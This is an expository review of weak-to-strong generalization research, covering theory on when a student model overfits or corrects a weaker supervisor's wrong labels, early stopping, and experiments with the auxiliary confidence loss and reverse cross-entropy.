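### When a student fits every wrong label

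A student can fit all the wrong labels it trains on and still correct its supervisor's errors on new items. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove this for a small image-like task. Each item has three parts, two containing clues to its class and one containing noise. Some clues are easy, but the hard ones can appear in positive or negative form with the same meaning, so the two forms cancel out for the supervisor, a linear model. The student is a two-layer network that can learn each form separately.

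In the main simulation, 40% of items had only easy clues, 30% had only hard clues, and 30% had both. The supervisor guessed on the items with only hard clues, which left it about 85% accurate. The student could learn the hard clues from the items with both kinds, which are like the overlapping film reviews described earlier.

When labels are scarce, the student fits them mainly by memorising each item's noise. This does little harm on new items, whose noise is different, provided the student has also learned the hard clues. Whether it has depends on

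N = n × b² × h⁴ / (s⁴ × d)

where n is the number of weak labels, b the share of items with both kinds of clue, h the strength of the hard clues, s the strength of the noise, and d the number of dimensions. If N is above a certain constant, the student's error is much lower than its supervisor's, which Oh and colleagues call benign overfitting. If N is below a smaller constant, the overfitting is harmful, and the student's error is at least 12% of the share of items with only hard clues. The theorem does not give the constants, but it shows how the requirements scale. Halving the share of items with both clues means the student needs four times as many labels, and halving the strength of the hard clues means it needs sixteen times as many.

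In the simulation, b was 0.3, h was 0.35, s was 0.1 and d was 2,000:

| Weak labels | N | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | The student fitted every label but stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | The student eventually beat its supervisor |
| 20,000 | 135 | The student became almost perfectly accurate, then declined |

Overfitting with 75 labels is harmful because the student has not learned the hard clues. The problem is too few useful examples, not copying, and more weak labels solve it.

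With abundant labels, the student learns the clues faster than it memorises noise. Oh and colleagues prove that at an early point in training the student gives the true answer on every training item, including those the supervisor mislabelled, and makes very few errors on new items. In simulations, its accuracy often fell later to about the supervisor's level or below, but they do not prove that this decline will happen.

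Their explanation relies on the training loss, which adjusts the student more when the student gives a label a low probability. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. A correct label then adjusts the student in proportion to 0.01, and a wrong label in proportion to 0.99, so one wrong label can balance 99 correct ones on equally clear items. Early in training, while the student is unsure of everything, each label has about the same effect, so the student learns the answer most labels give. Later, a minority of wrong labels can undo what the student learned.

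Oh and colleagues describe this as forgetting the hard clues. The student may then guess on hard items or repeat the supervisor's wrong answers, and accuracy alone doesn't show which it is doing. So even when we know wrong labels caused a decline, we can't assume all the new errors are copies.

They also tested different amounts of data on pairs of handwritten digits, which they altered by dimming some digits and surrounding each one with noise. The supervisor was about 86% accurate. Students trained on 500 weak labels scored 1.4 points lower than their supervisor, those trained on 1,000 scored 2.4 points higher, and those trained on 2,500 scored only 0.7 points higher. This fits the predicted rise and fall, but each figure is the average of only five runs, and students' scores had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points, so the decline after 1,000 labels could be partly chance.

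### When should training stop?

When labels are unlimited and the student could eventually copy its supervisor, stopping training early may be the only way to prevent copying. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that early stopping can work even in two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer. They also proved that, in a broader class of models that includes some with pretrained features, a student's error can approach zero only if its supervisor's does. In these models, a student whose supervisor is barely better than chance cannot become accurate.

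*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies the same kind of network at every stopping time. The supervisor has a limited number of units and learns as well as it can from unlimited correct data. The student has unlimited units and unlimited weak labels. During training, one part of the student's error falls as it learns the target, and another part rises as it picks up the supervisor's errors. If training never stops, the student ends up with exactly the supervisor's error.

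The best time to stop training depends on how complex the target is, because the student learns simple patterns first. With d inputs, learning a pattern of degree k (a measure of complexity roughly like the degree of a polynomial) takes time roughly proportional to d^(k+1). When the supervisor can represent the target, its remaining error is concentrated in patterns near the limit of its capacity. Training should therefore continue until the student has learned the target, but stop before it learns those more complex patterns. The timing can be less precise if the supervisor's capacity is well beyond what the target requires.

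If errors are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's for any target. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.01. When the target has a single degree that the supervisor can represent, a student that stops training at the right time can come within a constant factor of this limit.

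A target with several components may have no ideal stopping time. Oliveira and Paquette construct a target that is mostly of degree 2, with a very small part of degree 4. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's error. With 10 inputs, and ignoring constants, the supervisor's error is 0.001 and the student's lowest error is 0.00001. This is ten times the limit of 0.000001 given by the square of the supervisor's error.

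Early stopping helps much less when the supervisor cannot represent part of the target. In another of their examples, the supervisor learns the main degree-2 part with some error but learns almost none of a small degree-4 part. As the number of inputs grows, these two errors shrink at the same rate, so neither becomes negligible beside the other. Stopping early prevents the student from copying the degree-2 errors, but it can't supply the missing degree-4 part. At any stopping time, the student's error is lower by at most a constant factor.

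This is compatible with the result from Oh and colleagues, whose students learn clues that the supervisor cannot use. Their hard clues often appear alongside easy ones, so the student also learns about the hard clues from the supervisor's correct labels. By contrast, Oliveira and Paquette's components are uncorrelated, and labels based on one contain no information about the other.

They prove their theorems for formulas that approximate the networks' errors, so their results also depend on the assumption that the approximation becomes exact as the number of inputs grows. Their simulations agreed closely with the formulas.

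### Which predictions have language models tested?

The best-supported prediction for language models is that accuracy can rise and then fall during training. Burns and colleagues observed this before most of the theory existed, and the theory was developed partly to explain it, so their curves are not an independent test. They also don't show whether the decline begins where any of the formulas predicts.

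Some evidence suggests that the useful number of labels has an upper limit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports that a large 2025 study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, more teacher-labelled examples made students overfit to the teacher. The students' advantage over the teacher shrank towards zero, even when they had much more capacity than the teacher. This supports the general prediction but not the specific thresholds, which the active-bottleneck paper tested only in simulations of linear models. Oliveira and Paquette also tested their stopping times only in simulations.

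To test this directly on language models, researchers could train copies of one student on 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 labels from a single supervisor, with a strong ceiling for each amount of data. If each model passed over its data once, those with more labels would also train for more steps. A second set of runs with a fixed number of steps would separate the two effects. If the students copy label errors, their excess error on the supervisor's mistakes should eventually grow with the number of weak labels. If shared difficulty is the whole explanation, the excess should stay near zero for every number of labels, even if the students and ceilings all improve.

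## What does the auxiliary confidence loss do to each kind of error?

The auxiliary confidence loss pulls a student towards its own current answers during training, even when the weak labels disagree. This can stop the student from copying a wrong label when its own answer is right, but it strengthens the mistake when its own answer is wrong. In experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, the loss closed most of the gap to the ceiling for the largest student with the smallest supervisor, which suggests that the student had learned many of its errors from naive training. But they report no run that uses the loss to train the ceiling model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from less copying.

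### The formula

Let f be the probability that the student gives to "yes", and w the probability in the weak label. The loss is

(1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

where CE is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and a target. The target h is the student's own prediction, hardened to a definite answer. It equals 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

The weight α starts at zero, which is naive training, and rises steadily over the first 20% of training. It then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms combine into one:

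CE(f, (1 − α)w + αh)

So the student trains on a mixture of the weak label and its own answer.

The idea is older than weak-to-strong experiments. In self-training, a model labels data and then trains on its own labels. Entropy minimisation penalises a model for predictions close to 50%. The combined formula is close to bootstrapping, a method Reed and colleagues proposed in 2014 for training on noisy labels.

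### Who wins when student and label disagree?

Take items whose correct answer is "yes", and suppose that α is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Student's probability of "yes" | Weak label | Target in naive training | Target with the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (right) | 0.3 (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.825 |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.3 (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 (right) | 0.7 (right) | 0.7 | 0.925 |
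| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.7 (right) | 0.7 | 0.175 |

The auxiliary loss is meant for cases like the one where the student puts 0.7 on the correct answer but the label is wrong. Naive training would pull the student down to 0.3 and reverse its answer, but the auxiliary loss moves it up to 0.825, which prevents it from copying the error.

When the student is at 0.4 and the label is also wrong, the loss makes the error worse. The push on the student is proportional to the distance between its prediction and the target, so the push in the wrong direction grows from 0.1 to 0.325. If the item is too hard for the student, the error remains and the student becomes more confident in it. The bottom row shows that the loss also makes the student resist a correct label it would have learned from.

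With these settings, the target is at least 0.75 when the student answers "yes" and at most 0.25 when it answers "no", so no weak label, however confident, can directly reverse an answer. Training on other items can still change the answer, because the same weights produce all the answers.

The warm-up period matters because α is small early in training, so the weak labels dominate. With a maximum weight of 0.75, a wrong label of 0.3 can pull a correct student across the threshold for about the first 8% of training, and a more confident wrong label of 0.05 for about the first 13%. If the student copies an error in that time, the loss then reinforces the copied answer as if it were the student's own. That may be why the loss helped so little when the supervisor's answer was written into the prompt.

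If a student keeps all of its current answers instead of adopting every weak label, it does better on items where it is right and the label is wrong, and worse on items where it is wrong and the label is right. The net gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's. With a supervisor that is right on 60% of items, a student that is right on 75% gains 15 points by keeping its answers, while one that is right on 58% loses 2 points. Naive training doesn't make a student adopt every label, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the auxiliary confidence loss should help most when the student is much more accurate than its supervisor.

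The effect on errors from missing examples is less certain. The loss supplies no correct labels, so it will make a student that has learned nothing about irony more confident in its guesses about ironic reviews. But if the student can infer some of the correct labels from related reviews, the loss may help it build on them.

### Splitting each batch in half

The worked example used a fixed threshold of 0.5, but Burns and colleagues chose t for each batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it. Without a rule like this, a student could satisfy the second term of the loss by confidently answering "yes" to everything. Burns and colleagues saw poor results from related confidence losses when they left out the balancing or when one class was much more common than the other.

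Balancing can flip h for an individual item. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 but the batch median is 0.75, h becomes 0 instead of 1, and the target falls from 0.825 to 0.075. Some wrong values of h are unavoidable, because a random batch of 32 items rarely contains exactly 16 of each class. Even a student that ranked every item correctly would get about two per batch.

The rule also gives the student information that the naive student lacks, which is that half of all answers are "yes". Suppose a student ranks all the items correctly but answers "yes" on 70% of a balanced dataset. It gets 20% of the items wrong, and knowing the class frequencies would let it correct nearly all of these errors without understanding the items any better.

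This probably explains only a small part of the gain. Burns and colleagues found that balancing had little or no effect for most model pairs and datasets, although it improved results significantly in a few settings. They also say the method is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it can't be applied as it stands to chess moves or written text.

### What the loss did in 2023

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median PGR on the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student almost matched its ceiling. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. The loss also helped little or did harm when student and supervisor were close in capability, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

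This is roughly what the calculation above predicts, although the largest students also had a higher α, so student size was not the only variable. The researchers chose their settings using smaller models and eight of the datasets. They did not use GPT-4 or most of the datasets for this, so the large gain is unlikely to have come from tuning the method to the results.

The largest students also had a lot of relevant knowledge to protect from wrong labels, and it was easy to bring out. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues tried putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. This worked poorly for most models, but for the largest ones it was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. They warn that similar questions may have appeared in the pretraining data, so a student might copy more wrong labels on a task that its pretraining data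 did not cover.

The loss also reduced agreement between student and supervisor, mainly on the supervisor's errors. On two-answer tasks, as explained earlier, this mostly follows from the gain in accuracy. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%. A rise in PGR from 25% to 80% then takes the student from 67.5% to 84%, a gain of 16.5 points. If the naive student was already right on 95% of the items the supervisor got right, it can gain at most 3 points there. At least 13.5 points must come from items the supervisor got wrong.

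When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the confidence loss shrank the gain in PGR from stopping at the best true accuracy from the 15 points described earlier to about 5. It also reduced how much students learned a real supervisor's errors later in training.

A student that copies less should lose less accuracy late in training, so this result supports the copying explanation. But any method that makes it hard for students to change their answers, right or wrong, should also flatten the curve. Noisy measurement may account for part of the remaining 5 points, as in the naive runs.

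### Does the gain show that the errors were copied?

The best argument that the auxiliary confidence loss reduces copied label errors is that the student gets many more items right with the loss than without it, even though the pretrained model, the training items and the weak labels are the same in both runs. Those additional items cannot have been beyond the student's ability. A shortage of correct labels is not a natural explanation for the earlier mistakes either, since the loss adds none. The remaining explanation is that the weak labels did harm, most obviously because the student learned their errors.

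Another experiment in the same paper also suggests that a student's activations can contain the right answer when its output is wrong. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the models' activations. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy on a subset of the tasks, noticeably better than the weakly supervised students, though the correct labels used to train it may account for some of that difference. The same kind of classifier reached only 72% on models that had not been fine-tuned, while full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though the students often gave wrong ones.

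Methods like the auxiliary confidence loss can raise accuracy even when there are no wrong labels to copy. Self-training and entropy minimisation have produced some of the best results in semi-supervised learning, where a few items have reliable labels and the rest have none. There, a model improves because its own predictions help it use the unlabelled items.

Greater confidence can also help when the weak label is right but only slightly above 0.5. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the weak label is 0.55. Naive training keeps the student near 0.55, where a small change in its weights could make its answer wrong. With α at 0.75, a student that already favours "yes" gets a target of about 0.89. If this makes its answer more stable, the loss has removed an error that was not caused by a wrong label on that item.

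Burns and colleagues also tried other ways to keep students from fitting their labels too closely: stronger penalties on large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network, restricting fine-tuning to a small number of directions, and a loss designed to tolerate label noise. None clearly improved results. They did not tune these methods carefully, so this is only weak evidence that a looser fit is not enough. The student may need a definite alternative to the supervisor's answer, which the confidence loss provides.

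### The missing control

To find out how much of the gain depends on wrong labels, we need to know what the loss does to a model with correct ones. That takes one additional run, a strong ceiling trained with the confidence loss. The first row below uses the example above, and the second is invented:

| Training labels | Without the loss | With the loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 67.5% | 84% | 16.5 points |
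| Correct | 90% | 93% | 3 points |

The ceiling model has no supervisor errors to copy, so its 3-point gain must have another cause. If the loss helps the student by the same amount for the same reason, that leaves 13.5 points of the student's gain to attribute to errors in the weak labels. PGR also falls from 80% to 73% when it is measured against the improved ceiling.

Subtracting the ceiling's gain from the student's gives only an approximate result. A model at 90% has less room to improve than one at 67.5%, so the other benefits of the loss may be larger for the student than for the ceiling. The loss could also lower the ceiling, because it weakens the effect of correct labels on items the model gets wrong. In that case, the student's 16.5-point gain would understate how much harm from wrong labels the loss had prevented.

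Burns and colleagues adjusted the ceiling for a different method but report no equivalent adjustment for the confidence loss. Before training reward models, they fine-tuned the strong models on the text of the conversations, without preference labels. They recognised that this would also help a model trained on correct preferences, so they fine-tuned the ceiling model in the same way, and PGR still rose by 10 to 20 points.

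Two further runs would help to interpret the result. The first would split a naive student's answers evenly between "yes" and "no" after training, to show how much the class frequencies contribute. The second would compare students trained on randomly flipped labels with and without the loss. Naive students copy few random errors, so if the loss works by preventing copying, it should help much less with these labels than with a real supervisor's labels of the same accuracy.

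### A replication with open models

The research group EleutherAI found a much smaller effect when it used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B, with α set to 0.5. On 21 language datasets, excluding four where every model was almost perfect, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16.

If the loss made no difference, a result at least that good would occur by chance about once in 75 attempts. But tests that account for the size of each difference gave weaker results, with one-sided p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the declines on the other five datasets must have been fairly large compared with the gains. The team concluded that the evidence for a positive effect on a typical dataset was weak.

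This does not contradict the 2023 result, in which the effect was also small around where EleutherAI estimated its two models would fall among those tested by Burns and colleagues. The measure may also matter, because EleutherAI scored models by the probability that they would rank a random "yes" item above a random "no" item. A student that ranks items well but predicts "yes" too often is not penalized on this measure, so it would not show any benefit from information about the class frequencies.

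The team also tried two other ways of relying on the student's judgment. It trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the first student's answers, then repeated the process. Separately, it fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's activations and dropped the weak labels they most disagreed with. Neither method consistently improved on the original student. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, the student falls short of its ceiling mostly because it lacks knowledge that correct labels would have to teach, and a method that relies on what the student already knows could not close the gap.

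### Softer versions of the loss

Hardening the student's prediction affects which items the loss acts on most. If the student's unhardened probabilities replace h, the second term becomes a penalty on the entropy of its predictions. When the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, the hardened version pushes towards "yes" about nine times as strongly as the entropy penalty does. The entropy penalty mostly affects predictions that are already fairly confident, and has little effect when the student's prediction only narrowly disagrees with a wrong label.

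Neither Burns and colleagues nor EleutherAI found the entropy version convincing for fine-tuning. EleutherAI also tested a loss that skips items on which the student is already confident. Skipping them protects the student's confident answers from wrong labels without reinforcing those answers, but this loss was not convincingly better than ordinary cross-entropy either.

Burns and colleagues tried a compromise that multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities for each answer, then rescales them to add up to 1. With a weak label of 0.3, a student at 0.7 gets a target of 0.5 and a student at 0.4 gets 0.22. This pushes a mistaken student toward its error less than the main loss does, but it also protects a correct student less. In early tests, it beat naive training on two language tasks but did worse than the main loss. It needs no comparison across a batch, so it might be adapted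 to tasks where the model writes its answer.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes an adaptive confidence loss, which adjusts the balance between student and supervisor during training, and a Bayesian version that draws on several weak models. Gains from either would need the same control, since both could also improve a model trained on correct labels.

### Reversing the comparison

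A different approach keeps the supervisor as the only source of labels but changes how the student learns from them. Ordinary cross-entropy averages the logarithm of the student's probabilities, weighted by the supervisor's. Reverse cross-entropy exchanges the two roles:

−f ln w − (1 − f) ln(1 − w)

Reverse KL divergence, the version that appeared in the theory of misfit above, is this quantity minus the entropy of the student's prediction.

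On a single item, reverse cross-entropy gives no protection against copying. With a weak label of 0.3, it pushes the student all the way to a confident "no", whatever the student believed before. It is more useful when similar items have a mixture of right and wrong labels. Take a student at 0.99 on items whose correct answer is "yes":

| Weak label | Push under ordinary cross-entropy | Push under reverse cross-entropy |
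|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (right) | 0.29 towards "no" | 0.008 towards "yes" |
| 0.3 (wrong) | 0.69 towards "no" | 0.008 towards "no" |

Under ordinary cross-entropy, even a correct label lowers the student's confidence, because the label is less confident than the student. Under reverse cross-entropy, correct and wrong labels push equally hard in opposite directions, so the student learns the more common answer however confident it becomes. This removes the imbalance described earlier, in which one wrong label can offset many correct ones. It does not help with errors that fill a region, because most of the labels there are wrong.

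Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, compared these losses using GPT-2 models that learned to recognise harmless or helpful chatbot replies. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than ordinary KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12. Adding the confidence term improved students modestly, and they improved further when the combined loss used reverse rather than ordinary cross-entropy for the weak labels.

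We cannot tell from accuracy whether these students copied fewer errors or just learned more from the correct labels. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and a supervisor's biases, because it concentrates on the supervisor's preferred answer. This could happen, for example, when a supervisor is confidently wrong about irony.

### Confidence in theory and in later tests

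*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* offers a theoretical reason for encouraging confident students. Its bound has the form

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − reverse cross-entropy between student and weak labels + student's entropy + remainder

where both errors are cross-entropies against the truth, and all the terms are averages. The remainder is small when the student's predictions are close to a certain average over the supervisors that could have trained it. The paper concludes that students with lower entropy are more likely to beat their supervisors, and points out that the confidence loss lowers entropy.

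But confidence is useful only if the answers are right. In the worked example, the loss moves a mistaken student's probability for the correct answer from 0.4 towards 0.075. At 0.075, its entropy has fallen from 0.67 to 0.27, but its cross-entropy on the correct answer has risen from 0.92 to 2.59. With the weak label at 0.3, the reverse cross-entropy has also fallen, from 0.70 to 0.42. This loosens the bound, but the larger fall in entropy tightens it more. Without its remainder, the bound would therefore drop by about 0.13 while the student's error rises by 1.67, so the remainder has to make up the difference. The theory does not distinguish answers the student copied from answers it found too hard. Oh and colleagues, whose theory does follow students as they improve and then decline, leave the confidence loss to future work.

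The same paper, in its 2026 version, also contains the broadest recent test of the loss on several model families. The changes below are from ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over pairs of models:

| Task | Pairs of models | Pairs where the confidence loss did better | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising harmless replies | 6 | 1 | −0.1 points |
| Recognising helpful replies | 6 | 6 | +0.6 points |
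| Judging product reviews | 3 | 3 | +0.5 points |
| Classifying photographs | 2 | 1 | +0.7 points |

The students were GPT-2 and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, and image models for the photographs. Even these small gains are probably too high, because the paper reports the confidence loss's best result from several combinations of weight and warm-up, while ordinary cross-entropy had no such settings to choose from. On the product reviews, half a percentage point is five reviews out of 1,000.

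It is also unclear how closely this test matches the original method. In the paper's formula, the weight on the weak labels rises from zero, whereas in the 2023 version the weight on the student's own answers does. If the code follows the paper's formula, students started by training on their own guesses before they had learned the task, and the results are weak evidence about the original schedule.

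Reverse cross-entropy was less reliable here than in the earlier GPT-2 experiments. It did better than ordinary cross-entropy in all six pairs on helpful replies, but scored 0.5 to 1.1 points lower when Qwen models judged harmlessness. It scored 12 and 17 points lower on photographs, which had 1,000 possible classes.

A hybrid loss did better than either. It uses reverse cross-entropy for the 5 to 30% of weak labels the supervisor is least confident about, and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. It was more accurate than the confidence loss in 16 of the 17 pairs, usually by less than half a point, though its best setting was also chosen after the results were known. The hybrid doesn't use the student's own answers as labels, so its gains suggest that, on these tasks, better handling of low-confidence labels can help as much as letting the student's answers override the supervisor's.

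That approach depends on the supervisor being unsure when it is wrong. The supervisors in the 2023 experiments usually were, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that on complex tasks, models are often highly confident in fluent but incorrect answers. Some of the wrong labels would then have the strongest influence on the student.
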